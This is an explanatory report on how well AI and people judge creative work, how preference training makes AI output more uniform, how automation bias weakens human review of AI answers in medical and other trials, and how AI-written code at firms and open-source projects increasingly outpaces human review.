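A writer can produce good work and still judge it poorly, and a designer choosing among forty logo drafts needs good judgement. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the scores that people and an AI judge gave to human and AI stories on 11 dimensions of creativity, when neither knew who had written them. People found the two sets largely indistinguishable, with small advantages for the AI stories on authenticity and elaboration. The AI judge strongly favoured the AI stories and gave every one of them full marks for originality, value and creativity, so those scores could not help anyone choose between them.

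AI models also judge visual design poorly. *PerceptUI* (2026) tested whether models could guess from screenshots which of two web pages people preferred. All of them agreed poorly with the human choices, and a model trained for such judgements did only slightly better. The paper suggests that some preferences depend on how a page behaves, which a still image doesn't show.

But people disagree about interfaces too. In *DesignPref* (2025), trained designers each compared 600 pairs of app screens. Two designers chose the same screen 62.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent by chance. By the same reasoning as for the safety researchers' ratings of proposals, even a flawless judge would match any one designer only about 75 per cent of the time. The designers agreed more about forms and search pages, and hardly at all about camera and media-player screens.

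In much of interface design, then, designers agree too little to give the joint verdict that Hume's standard requires, and the popular view that taste is personal fits better. The project therefore aimed to capture designers' personal preferences. A model can learn one client's taste without determining which screen is really better, but it needs enough examples of that client's choices.

### How training for taste makes work alike

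Companies usually teach taste through comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A separate program called a reward model learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer raters choose, and the company then adjusts the main model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative, skips the reward model and trains the main model directly on the pairs.

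Developers can hire experts as the raters, as Taste Labs does, and give them a shared scoring guide. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), 11 professional evaluators spent eight hours learning to apply such a guide to one set of writing samples. They then scored each piece from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three evaluators agreed on the better piece. They were building a test for AI judges, but training on pairs chosen this way would leave out work that good critics disagree about.

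Experts can also help train AI by correcting its work. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025), designers commented on AI-made screens or sketched changes to them. An AI revised the screens to follow the comments, and the researchers labelled each revision as better than the original. Each comment thus produced another training pair, showing what the designer wanted changed.

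Training on average preference tends to make a model's work more uniform. Suppose 60 per cent of raters like rounded lettering on a bakery's logo and 40 per cent like hand-drawn lettering. A model that varies its logos in the same proportions pleases a random rater 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that always uses rounded lettering pleases 60 per cent, so training rewards it for dropping the hand-drawn style. Its output then fails the popular test, because 40 per cent of people never get the lettering they like. It may also fail Hume's test, because the raters need not be good critics. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model from its starting point, which weakens the effect.

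Raters may also prefer what is familiar. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites research that attributes much of the sameness in AI text to this preference, and other research that traces the recurring names, settings and professions in AI stories to the ratings data. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which variety dropped after training on human ratings but not after the training stage before it. In other model families, the earlier stage reduces variety more, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026).

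*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed two families of small models through each stage of training, testing them as both writers and judges of short stories. By the end, one family's stories were 7 to 9 per cent less surprising to an outside model, and the other's 24 to 25 per cent less. Training hardly increased the models' preference for predictable stories when they acted as judges, but it made their judgements depend more on story length and the order of presentation. When asked which text was "more creative", the trained judges no longer reliably preferred a story to its own words in scrambled order. Training on preferences had changed what these models wrote without making them better judges, though larger models may well do better.

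It is less clear how similar the work of different companies' models is. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of its open-ended requests. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average, which suggested that models from different makers were converging. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three of the central results. The original study had reported that the models' metaphors for time fell into just two clusters, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that they did not. They also objected that the study had compared answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests, which would make almost any set of answers look alike. Some excess similarity remained under a fairer comparison, though they do not claim to have settled how much.

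AI can also make different people's writing more alike. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, also cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, AI help raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another. In *Now Entering*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Horwath (2026) expects the same among businesses, and compares rival firms that use the same few models to firms that have all hired the same employee.

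If he is right, a designer who can see that the first draft resembles every other bakery's logo has a skill worth paying for, at least to clients who want to stand out. But that advantage probably won't last long. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the instructions reliably made answers more varied, and further training can also restore variety. The models fine-tuned on single authors lost most of the standard AI style, at a median cost of $81 per author.

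### Paying for a human maker

Some people may want a human maker whatever the quality of the work, as Adam Ozimek argues in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*. Edwin Votey invented the player piano in 1895, but bars and hotels still hire pianists. More than 200,000 Americans work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since at least 1850. Restaurants have had tablets that take orders and payment since 2013, but the country still has 1.9 million waiters. Ozimek believes the "human touch" these workers provide is a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it as they get richer. If AI makes people richer, it should raise demand for such work.

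Ozimek admits that the human touch did not save the jobs of the musicians who accompanied silent films, or of most makers of handmade furniture. In *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), a podcast about the essay, he also says that the human touch is hard to measure. One reader objected that America's population has more than quadrupled since 1900 while the number of musicians has grown only two and a half times, so there are about half as many musicians per person. This seriously weakens the case for optimism based on musicians. Still, many people make a living from music, even though recordings have been a cheap substitute for most of that time.

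Experiments that vary the stated author test the preference for human origin more directly. In *Bot or not*, a study co-authored by Deena Weisberg of Villanova University, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. The researchers told them who had written it, sometimes falsely. Readers rated the AI stories higher on average, but they also rated stories higher when they believed a person had written them. In follow-up studies, readers were no better than chance overall at telling AI stories from human ones. Those who said they knew a lot about AI did better, but saying they knew a lot about literature made no such difference.

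Labelling work as AI-made has similar effects elsewhere. *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) describes University of Michigan research in which people found identical writing less authentic and less enjoyable when they believed AI had helped with it. Results for music are mixed. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) describes several experiments in which the supposed composer made no consistent difference, and others in which listeners gave lower ratings to music they thought was made by AI.

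People's stated preferences may also be a poor guide to what they will pay for. In an experiment that News Minimalist summarised in *Study reveals people value AI stories equally to human ones*, more than 650 people read a ChatGPT story, and half of them believed the writer Jason Brown had written it. Both groups were equally willing to spend time and money on it.

A preference for work made by humans can keep people employed even if their taste is no better than AI's. Ozimek gives the example of a supposed Picasso that sold for $2 million and lost its appeal when it turned out to be a forgery, though it looked exactly like Picasso's work. He also points out that terrible bands get paid to play in bars while recordings of the best music ever made are almost free.

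The preference also depends on buyers knowing who did the work, and readers, unlike hotel guests watching a pianist, usually can't see who wrote a novel. In 2026 readers accused three of the five winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, and a detection tool supported the accusation, but the publisher's check was inconclusive, according to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*. The preference is probably worth very little to the bakery's designer, because the people who buy the bread see only the logo on the bag.

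## How well do people catch mistakes in AI output?

People often miss an AI's mistakes, and they are more likely to make the same mistakes if they have seen its answer. In medical experiments, doctors given wrong AI advice still answered correctly between a fifth and somewhat more than half of the time. Reviewers also change some correct answers to wrong ones, so review can do harm even when they catch most mistakes.

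Psychologists call the main danger automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. They first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. Mosier and colleagues, who named the bias, divided the errors it causes into omissions and commissions, according to Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*. A radiologist makes an omission error when she overlooks a tumour because the software didn't mark it. She makes a commission error when she correctly judges a shadow to be harmless but changes her mind because the software marked it as a tumour.

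### The arithmetic of review

Let p be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong. Let q be the catch rate, the share of those errors that a reviewer notices and corrects, and let f be the wrong-override rate, the share of correct AI answers that she replaces with incorrect ones. The error rate after review is then

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)f

where p(1 − q) is the errors she misses and (1 − p)f is the errors she adds. Review helps only if she removes more errors than she adds, which means that pq must be greater than (1 − p)f.

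The table shows what would happen to 1,000 answers if a reviewer caught 60 per cent of errors and wrongly overrode 1.5 per cent of correct answers.

| AI errors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | 60 | 40 | 13.5 | 53.5 (5.35%) |
| 24.4 (2.4%) | 14.6 | 9.8 | 14.6 | 24.4 (2.4%) |
| 20 (2%) | 12 | 8 | 14.7 | 22.7 (2.27%) |

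When the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the checker nearly halves the error rate. When it is wrong 2 per cent of the time, she raises the error rate to 2.27 per cent even though she is just as careful, because every 1,000 answers contain only 20 mistakes for her to find and 980 correct answers she could spoil. She breaks even when the AI's error rate is f/(q + f), or about 2.4 per cent, where q is the share of mistakes she corrects and f is the share of correct answers she spoils.

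The formula gives all errors equal weight, but they are rarely equally bad. In the last row she catches 12 errors and adds 14.7, so review is still worthwhile if the errors she catches would have done, on average, at least a quarter more harm than the ones she adds. A hospital, for example, may accept several needless follow-up tests for each cancer that a reviewer finds.

The catch rate may also fall as AI improves, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Margondai and colleagues cite research showing that people get worse over time at monitoring a system that seldom fails. They also describe an experiment in which recruiters given a better AI evaluated résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one. Suppose a firm's AI improves from 10 per cent errors to 4 per cent, and its reviewer's catch rate drops from 60 to 30 per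 cent as a result. If she also wrongly changes 1.5 per cent of correct outputs in both cases, the final error rate falls only from 5.35 to 4.24 per cent, which is slightly worse than the 4 per cent the firm would now have without her.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what a patient needs next. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had simulated it. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

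| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Implied error rate over the 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The last column comes from putting the other figures into the review formula. The suggestions alone were wrong 30 per cent of the time, and only the five very experienced radiologists improved on that, by about one percentage point. Radiologists also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions, perhaps because neighbouring categories are hard to tell apart. With catch and override rates like those of the inexperienced group, review would help only if the AI were wrong more than half the time.

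It is harder to say how much of this was automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues compared readings made with right and wrong suggestions but did not compare either with unaided readings, and radiologists working alone would also have misjudged some of the 12 images. The suggestions were also wrong unusually often, 30 per cent of the time, and *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the experiment's figures directly to practice.

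A smaller 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers assess 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3 per cent of those scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3 per cent with it. The figure fell from 60.0 to 46.7 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3 per cent for very experienced readers. Each figure is based on only 30 readings.

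Skilled people can do worse with software's help. Roy and colleagues cite a study by Povyakalo and others of older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the share of cancers found by the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the share found by the six strongest by 14.5 points. A strong reader has more correct judgements to abandon, and may start to rely on the software to point out where to look.

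Some of this deference may not be specific to AI. Roy and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gaube and others, who gave clinicians the same advice but told some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. Wrong advice made the clinicians less accurate by about the same amount in both cases. A human colleague who was wrong as often as the AI might therefore mislead reviewers too.

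### Doctors given wrong answers by a chatbot

Radiologists in these experiments saw a category or a mark on an image. Chatbots also give reasons in fluent prose, which doctors may find harder to resist. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically, and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For a random half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

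The doctors with flawed suggestions scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent. Only half of their cases contained planted errors, so the drop in accuracy on those cases was presumably about twice the average. That would mean their leading diagnosis was still right in about 54 to 62 per cent of those cases, depending on whether one uses the trial's adjusted gap of 18.3 points or the raw gap.

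This result is much better than the radiologists' 20 to 46 per cent, but the comparison is rough. About 30 per cent of the doctors never consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, and those who did could check its suggestions against conventional medical references. The trial also shows the limits of general training, since even doctors who had practised evaluating AI output did worse when it was wrong.

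Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw the answer of an AI system that searches medical literature and cites its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answers.

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But the AI was right in most of these 736 decisions, so the doctors gained by agreeing with it. To see whether they could resist the AI's mistakes, Chanda and colleagues looked at the 48 decisions in which the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of them (64.6 per cent).

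Doctors were much more likely to reject the AI's wrong answers when its sources didn't seem to support them. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the AI's, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. They also accepted correct answers more often when the sources seemed supportive, 76.9 per cent of the time compared with 34 per cent. The doctors rated the sources themselves, so some may have found a source supportive because the answer had already convinced them. Even so, the result is worrying, because careful reviewers are told to read the cited source.

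### Why measured rates of bias differ so much

Other researchers report much lower rates. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In about 7 per cent of assessments, the experts gave up a correct first estimate to follow wrong AI guidance, which the researchers counted as automation bias. Earlier research in other medical fields found rates of 6 to 11 per cent. In a 2026 trial of AI for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer in 12 observations, or 0.2 per cent. Yet the radiologists in the mammography experiment failed to correct between 55 and 80 per cent of the wrong suggestions.

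Much of the difference between these rates comes from the denominator researchers choose, and the dermatology results can yield almost any of them. In 17 decisions, a doctor abandoned a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI.

| Decisions counted | Right answers abandoned after wrong advice | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 17 of 736 | 2.3% |
| Doctor right at first | 17 of 521 | 3.3% |
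| Doctor right at first, AI wrong | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Doctor right at first, AI wrong, citation seemed to support it | 15 of 23 | 65% |

A bias rate measured over all assessments depends on how often the AI is wrong. If reviewers follow half of an AI's wrong answers, bias affects 15 per cent of assessments when the AI is wrong 30 per cent of the time, but only 1 per cent when it is wrong 2 per cent of the time. The figure of 0.2 per cent may therefore reflect the accuracy of the lung-pathology AI more than how well pathologists check it. The review formula requires the share of the AI's errors that reviewers correct, which a low rate over all assessments doesn't reveal.

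Researchers also disagree about what counts as bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee doctors, counted every answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion, including those from trainees who would have made the same mistake alone. Rosbach and colleagues avoided that problem by requiring a correct first estimate, but an expert may change her estimate after a two-week gap even without AI advice, so some of their 7 per cent may be ordinary inconsistency rather than bias.

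Some of the differences are real. In Rosbach's study, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because pathologists relied more on the AI's estimate. More experienced pathologists relied on it less. People also defer more when an answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education. This might explain why AI estimates of tumour percentage, which an expert can check by looking at the image again, misled people less than debatable AI mammogram categories.

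Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. The dermatologists and pathologists had given their own answers first, whereas the radiologists saw a suggestion while they were still deciding.

Reviewers seem to have done well in at least one trial. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of an AI's responses. The researchers concluded that cardiologists overseeing the AI usually caught them. The cardiologists described many of the fabrications as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. The 6.5 per cent may leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, because it relies on the cardiologists' own reports of how often fabrications occurred.

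### Do people and AI do better together?

Doctors usually do better with AI than without it, but a hospital deciding whether to pay a doctor to review the AI's work would want to know whether the two together do better than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered 370 such comparisons from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone, roughly the difference between the 50th percentile and the 41st. The combination did better than the person alone when the person was the stronger of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

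In one experiment from their collection, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks, judging whether hotel reviews were fake and identifying birds in photographs. People alone were right 55 per cent of the time on the reviews and 81 per cent on the birds. With the AI's predictions, they were right 69 per cent of the time on the reviews, which was worse than the AI alone, and 90 per cent on the birds.

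With the hotel reviews, errors rose from 27 to 31 per cent, so by the review formula people must have overridden at least 5.5 per cent of the AI's correct answers. With the birds, errors fell from 27 to 10 per cent, so people must have caught at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

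In more than 95 per cent of the systems the meta-analysis examined, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so its results are mostly about review. On tasks that required choosing between fixed options, human-AI pairs did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone. On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the pairs did 0.19 standard deviations better, but this is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. The difference may arise because a person can improve a draft without first deciding whether it is right or wrong.

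There are reasons to discount the overall result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. In a small experiment, the partner that scored higher may have been lucky, which makes its score a slightly too demanding standard. Employers also often don't know in advance which partner is better.

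In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the same pattern in experiments with generative AI. Almost none of the 420 papers they covered had been available for their first analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. Pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this was a correlation.

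The 2026 analysis also depended on people checking AI work. AI agents searched the literature, screened 15,495 records, read the papers and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage and had an AI from a different family check more. They call their own checks a sanity check and warn that models from different families may make similar errors.

Trials with doctors mostly fit the same pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on written cases and doctors without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent. In a 2025 trial of 58 doctors trained to use AI, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, access to a model raised scores from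 42.6 to 71.4 per cent, but the model alone still scored 11.5 points higher, so training had not made the doctors a useful check on it.

Doctors came closest to matching the AI in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). The researchers instructed GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the doctor's and point out where the two disagreed. Doctors scored 85 per cent if they saw the AI's analysis first and 82 per cent if they gave their own first, compared with 75 per cent without AI. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, which was not significantly different from either group that used it. Among doctors who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

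If people and AI make different mistakes, as the journal editors and the trained models did, a reviewer who is less accurate than an AI could still improve on its answers. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested this with 416 online workers on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying. Majority votes of three people working without help were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3 per cent of the time. But on 12.7 per cent of all the questions, the people were right and the model was wrong. Somebody who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78 per cent of the time.

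People corrected fewer of the AI's errors when they saw its suggestions. In one version, they saw the model's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason. On the questions the model had got wrong, they answered 20.6 per cent correctly, down from 36.7 per cent without help. They did 7.3 percentage points better on the questions the model had got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. An employer who measured only overall accuracy would not have noticed that people were correcting fewer AI errors. The comparison was not randomised, but a second method of assistance, using Google's Gemini, produced a similar drop.

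Keeping the two sets of answers separate and choosing between them afterwards avoids this problem, but Shi and colleagues found no reliable way to choose. They tried 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and forms of assistance, with several rules for choosing between the person and the AI. Even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone. A similar approach in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) gained only 0.4 points over the AI. The model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so the researchers could not use its confidence to decide which questions to give to people.

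## What happens when AI produces more than people can check?

When AI produces more than people have time to check, they check a smaller share and let machines check much of the rest. The experiments on automation bias don't show this, because every participant had a fixed number of answers to judge. At work that number can grow, and how many mistakes people catch then depends on whether anyone checks the answers at all.

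### A model of the checking bottleneck

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) built an economic model of this problem in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Agrawal and colleagues treat judgement as what stays scarce when AI makes prediction easy. Catalini and colleagues expect AI agents to acquire much of that judgement too, and they think the limit will then be the time people have for checking. A manager who can judge one agent's work may be unable to judge the work of a hundred agents at once. In MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), Catalini predicts that the value of human work will shift to "knowing what to ask and being certain the result is correct".

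The model ranks all tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. Having AI do task i costs i/K, where K combines computing power with the knowledge AI can draw on. AI takes over any task that it can do for less than the wage w. If w is 1 and K is 0.3, AI does the easiest 30 per cent of tasks. If K triples, it does 90 per cent.

The cost of checking a result is w × t/S, where w is the checker's wage, t is the time it takes to find out whether the result was right, and S is the checker's experience. A programmer learns of some coding errors within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to find out whether a start-up was a good bet. A firm pays for checking only if the cost is below its budget, B. More computing power lowers the cost of doing a task but doesn't appear in the formula for the cost of checking it.

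Suppose people can check 40 per cent of tasks, spread evenly across those AI can and can't do. When AI does 30 per cent of all tasks, people can check 12 of those 30 percentage points, and 18 go unchecked. When AI does 90 per cent, 54 points go unchecked. Catalini and colleagues define a "measurability gap" as the share of tasks AI can do minus the share people can check. In this example it rises from −10 to +50 points. They acknowledge that the gap can mislead. Here it is negative at first, even though AI is already doing 18 per cent of all tasks unchecked.

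The two costs divide work into four zones. The table gives an everyday example of each.

| Zone | Can AI do it cheaply? | Can people afford to check it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Typing up a shop's receipts, which the owner can compare with the bank statement |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Writing a retirement savings plan, which may take 30 years to prove sound or unsound |
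| Human artisan | No | Yes | Fixing a dripping tap, since anybody can see whether it has stopped |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Bringing up a child |

Checking would do the most good in the runaway risk zone, but firms there don't pay for it. How much a firm spends on checking depends largely on who bears the cost of a failure. A hospital that must compensate injured patients has good reason to hire an expert checker. A firm whose mistakes do a little harm to many people, or surface only years later, can make more money by skipping the check. Checking can therefore be scarce and badly needed without anyone earning a living from it.

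Hiring more experienced checkers may not help either. Someone with twice the experience checks in half the time, but if she charges two and a half times as much per hour, the check costs 25 per cent more. Catalini and colleagues expect the best checkers to end up at a few large firms that can afford to guarantee AI's work, while everyone else makes do with unchecked output.

Much of this rests on assumption. Catalini and colleagues assume both cost formulas, and take wages, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given. They then derive four results:

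- AI's reach approaches all tasks as computing power grows, while people's experience limits the share they can check.
- That experience shrinks if AI takes over the routine work that builds it and nobody adds practice to compensate.
- AI systems drift away from what people want unless people keep spending time on overseeing them.
- Stricter liability, more practice and better tools for seeing what an AI did all raise the share of work that people can check.

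Each proof takes only a few lines, so the results are about as reliable as the formulas behind them. Catalini and colleagues haven't fitted the model to data, and they don't estimate how wide the gap is or how fast it is growing.

The formula also seems to overstate the cost of checking tasks whose results take a long time to appear. It multiplies the checker's wage by the entire time until the result is known, on the grounds that she is responsible for the outcome until then. But being responsible for a savings plan for 30 years costs far less than working on it for 30 years.

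### Can machines do the checking?

In some fields, checking isn't always limited by human time, though Catalini and colleagues assume it is. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks every step, however long the proof is. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they meant to prove, but that usually takes far less reading than checking the proof would.

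Catalini and colleagues accept this, and they put mathematical proofs and protein folding among the fields where people can confirm an answer without understanding how the AI found it. But their definition of checking also removes part of the problem. Once a machine can run a check, such as a unit test (a small program that tests whether one part of a larger program gives the right result), they count it as carrying out the work and no longer as checking. The checking that remains therefore depends on human time by definition. The effect on jobs depends on how much of it will be left, and their model doesn't determine that.

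AI can also review work without a formal rule, by reading it as a colleague would. Catalini and colleagues allow for this in an extension of their model, where the cost of checking falls as computing power grows. They expect AI checking to create false confidence, because the AI that checks may have the same blind spots as the AI that did the work. If an AI gets 10 per cent of its answers wrong, a second AI with unrelated weaknesses might miss a fifth of those errors, leaving 2 per cent of answers wrong. One with the same weaknesses might miss four-fifths, leaving 8 per cent wrong. The worry is reasonable, but the large penalty for shared blind spots is only an assumption in their model.

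### One company's pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a firm that produced more with AI than its reviewers could check. The unnamed firm sells software to other businesses and doesn't limit its engineers' use of AI tools. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a one-year goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to code, which colleagues may review before somebody merges it. The study covers 196,212 pull requests and the work of 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

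Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase would probably have happened without AI. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, they put the gain from AI at about 1.5 times. Developers don't seem to have raised their counts by splitting work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

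The number of pull requests at the firm rose 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. Each reviewer had about twice as many to check, and they were longer. By the end, the firm was labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored.

The next table applies the study's percentages to every 100 pull requests at the start and the 310 that replaced them.

| What a person did | Before | April 2026 |
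|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Automated review made up for much of this, rising from about 19 to 84 per cent of pull requests and overtaking human review within months of the target. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and handled the extra load by approving roughly twice as many without comment. These silent approvals don't prove neglect, since a reviewer may read a good change carefully and have nothing to add.

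Pull requests that still got a human comment did not move any faster. The slowest tenth of them took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, and at least about 73 hours in 2026. Waiting times across the firm fell in 2026 only because more changes skipped this kind of review. The firm reduced the human checking each change received instead of hiring reviewers in proportion to the work.

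### What a flat revert rate can show

This did not cause an obvious collapse in quality. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, usually because something broke, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes by the same developer in the same project in the week after a merge. These were 5.3 percentage points more common after AI-authored changes, but new features were also 4.8 points more common, so the developers seem to have been busier in general.

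A flat revert rate is good evidence that AI code did not cause far more quick, visible failures than before. It is much weaker evidence about mistakes that nobody has noticed. The revert rate is roughly the share of changes with a serious error multiplied by the share of those errors that somebody finds and undoes. It is 1 per cent if 2 per cent of changes are faulty and people find half of the faults, but also if 4 per cent are faulty and people find a quarter. A rise in faults could have gone undetected here, because people who read less of the code are less likely to notice what is wrong with it.

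Developers can also fix a bug without reverting the change that caused it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers had no access to the firm's list of known bugs, so they can't tell whether AI was helping developers fix old bugs or creating new ones. Reverts also don't capture code that works but is hard to maintain, and most of the firm's AI code was only a few months old when the study ended.

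The flat rate also has more encouraging possible explanations. Human reviewers may never have caught many serious bugs, or automated reviewers may be about as good at catching them. In either case, the firm lost little by relying less on people, and human checking was less useful than it seemed.

### Open-source projects and other firms

Public code shows a similar but milder pattern. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. They compared early 2024, when they could detect no AI-written pull requests, with the three quarters up to June 2026.

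People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no detected AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with detected AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the results by contributor, so it probably comes from a small number of prolific people. The 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter had the least review, with people reviewing fewer than 30 per cent of their changes. That share was down from about half in early 2024, though in projects active throughout the study it was closer to 40 per cent.

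By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36 per cent as many comments per 1,000 lines of code on AI pull requests as they had in early 2024, and 46 per cent as many on other pull requests. Meanwhile, the median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code. Together, these figures suggest that the total number of comments per contributor barely changed. At the software firm, too, the typical reviewer wrote about as many comments as before while the amount of code multiplied.

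Review comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since AI may produce wordier code that needs fewer comments per line, and automated reviewers may already have raised the small points. Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI use in only 17 per cent of pull requests, so the group with no detected use probably includes plenty of AI code. But some of the people closest to the technology describe the same change. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

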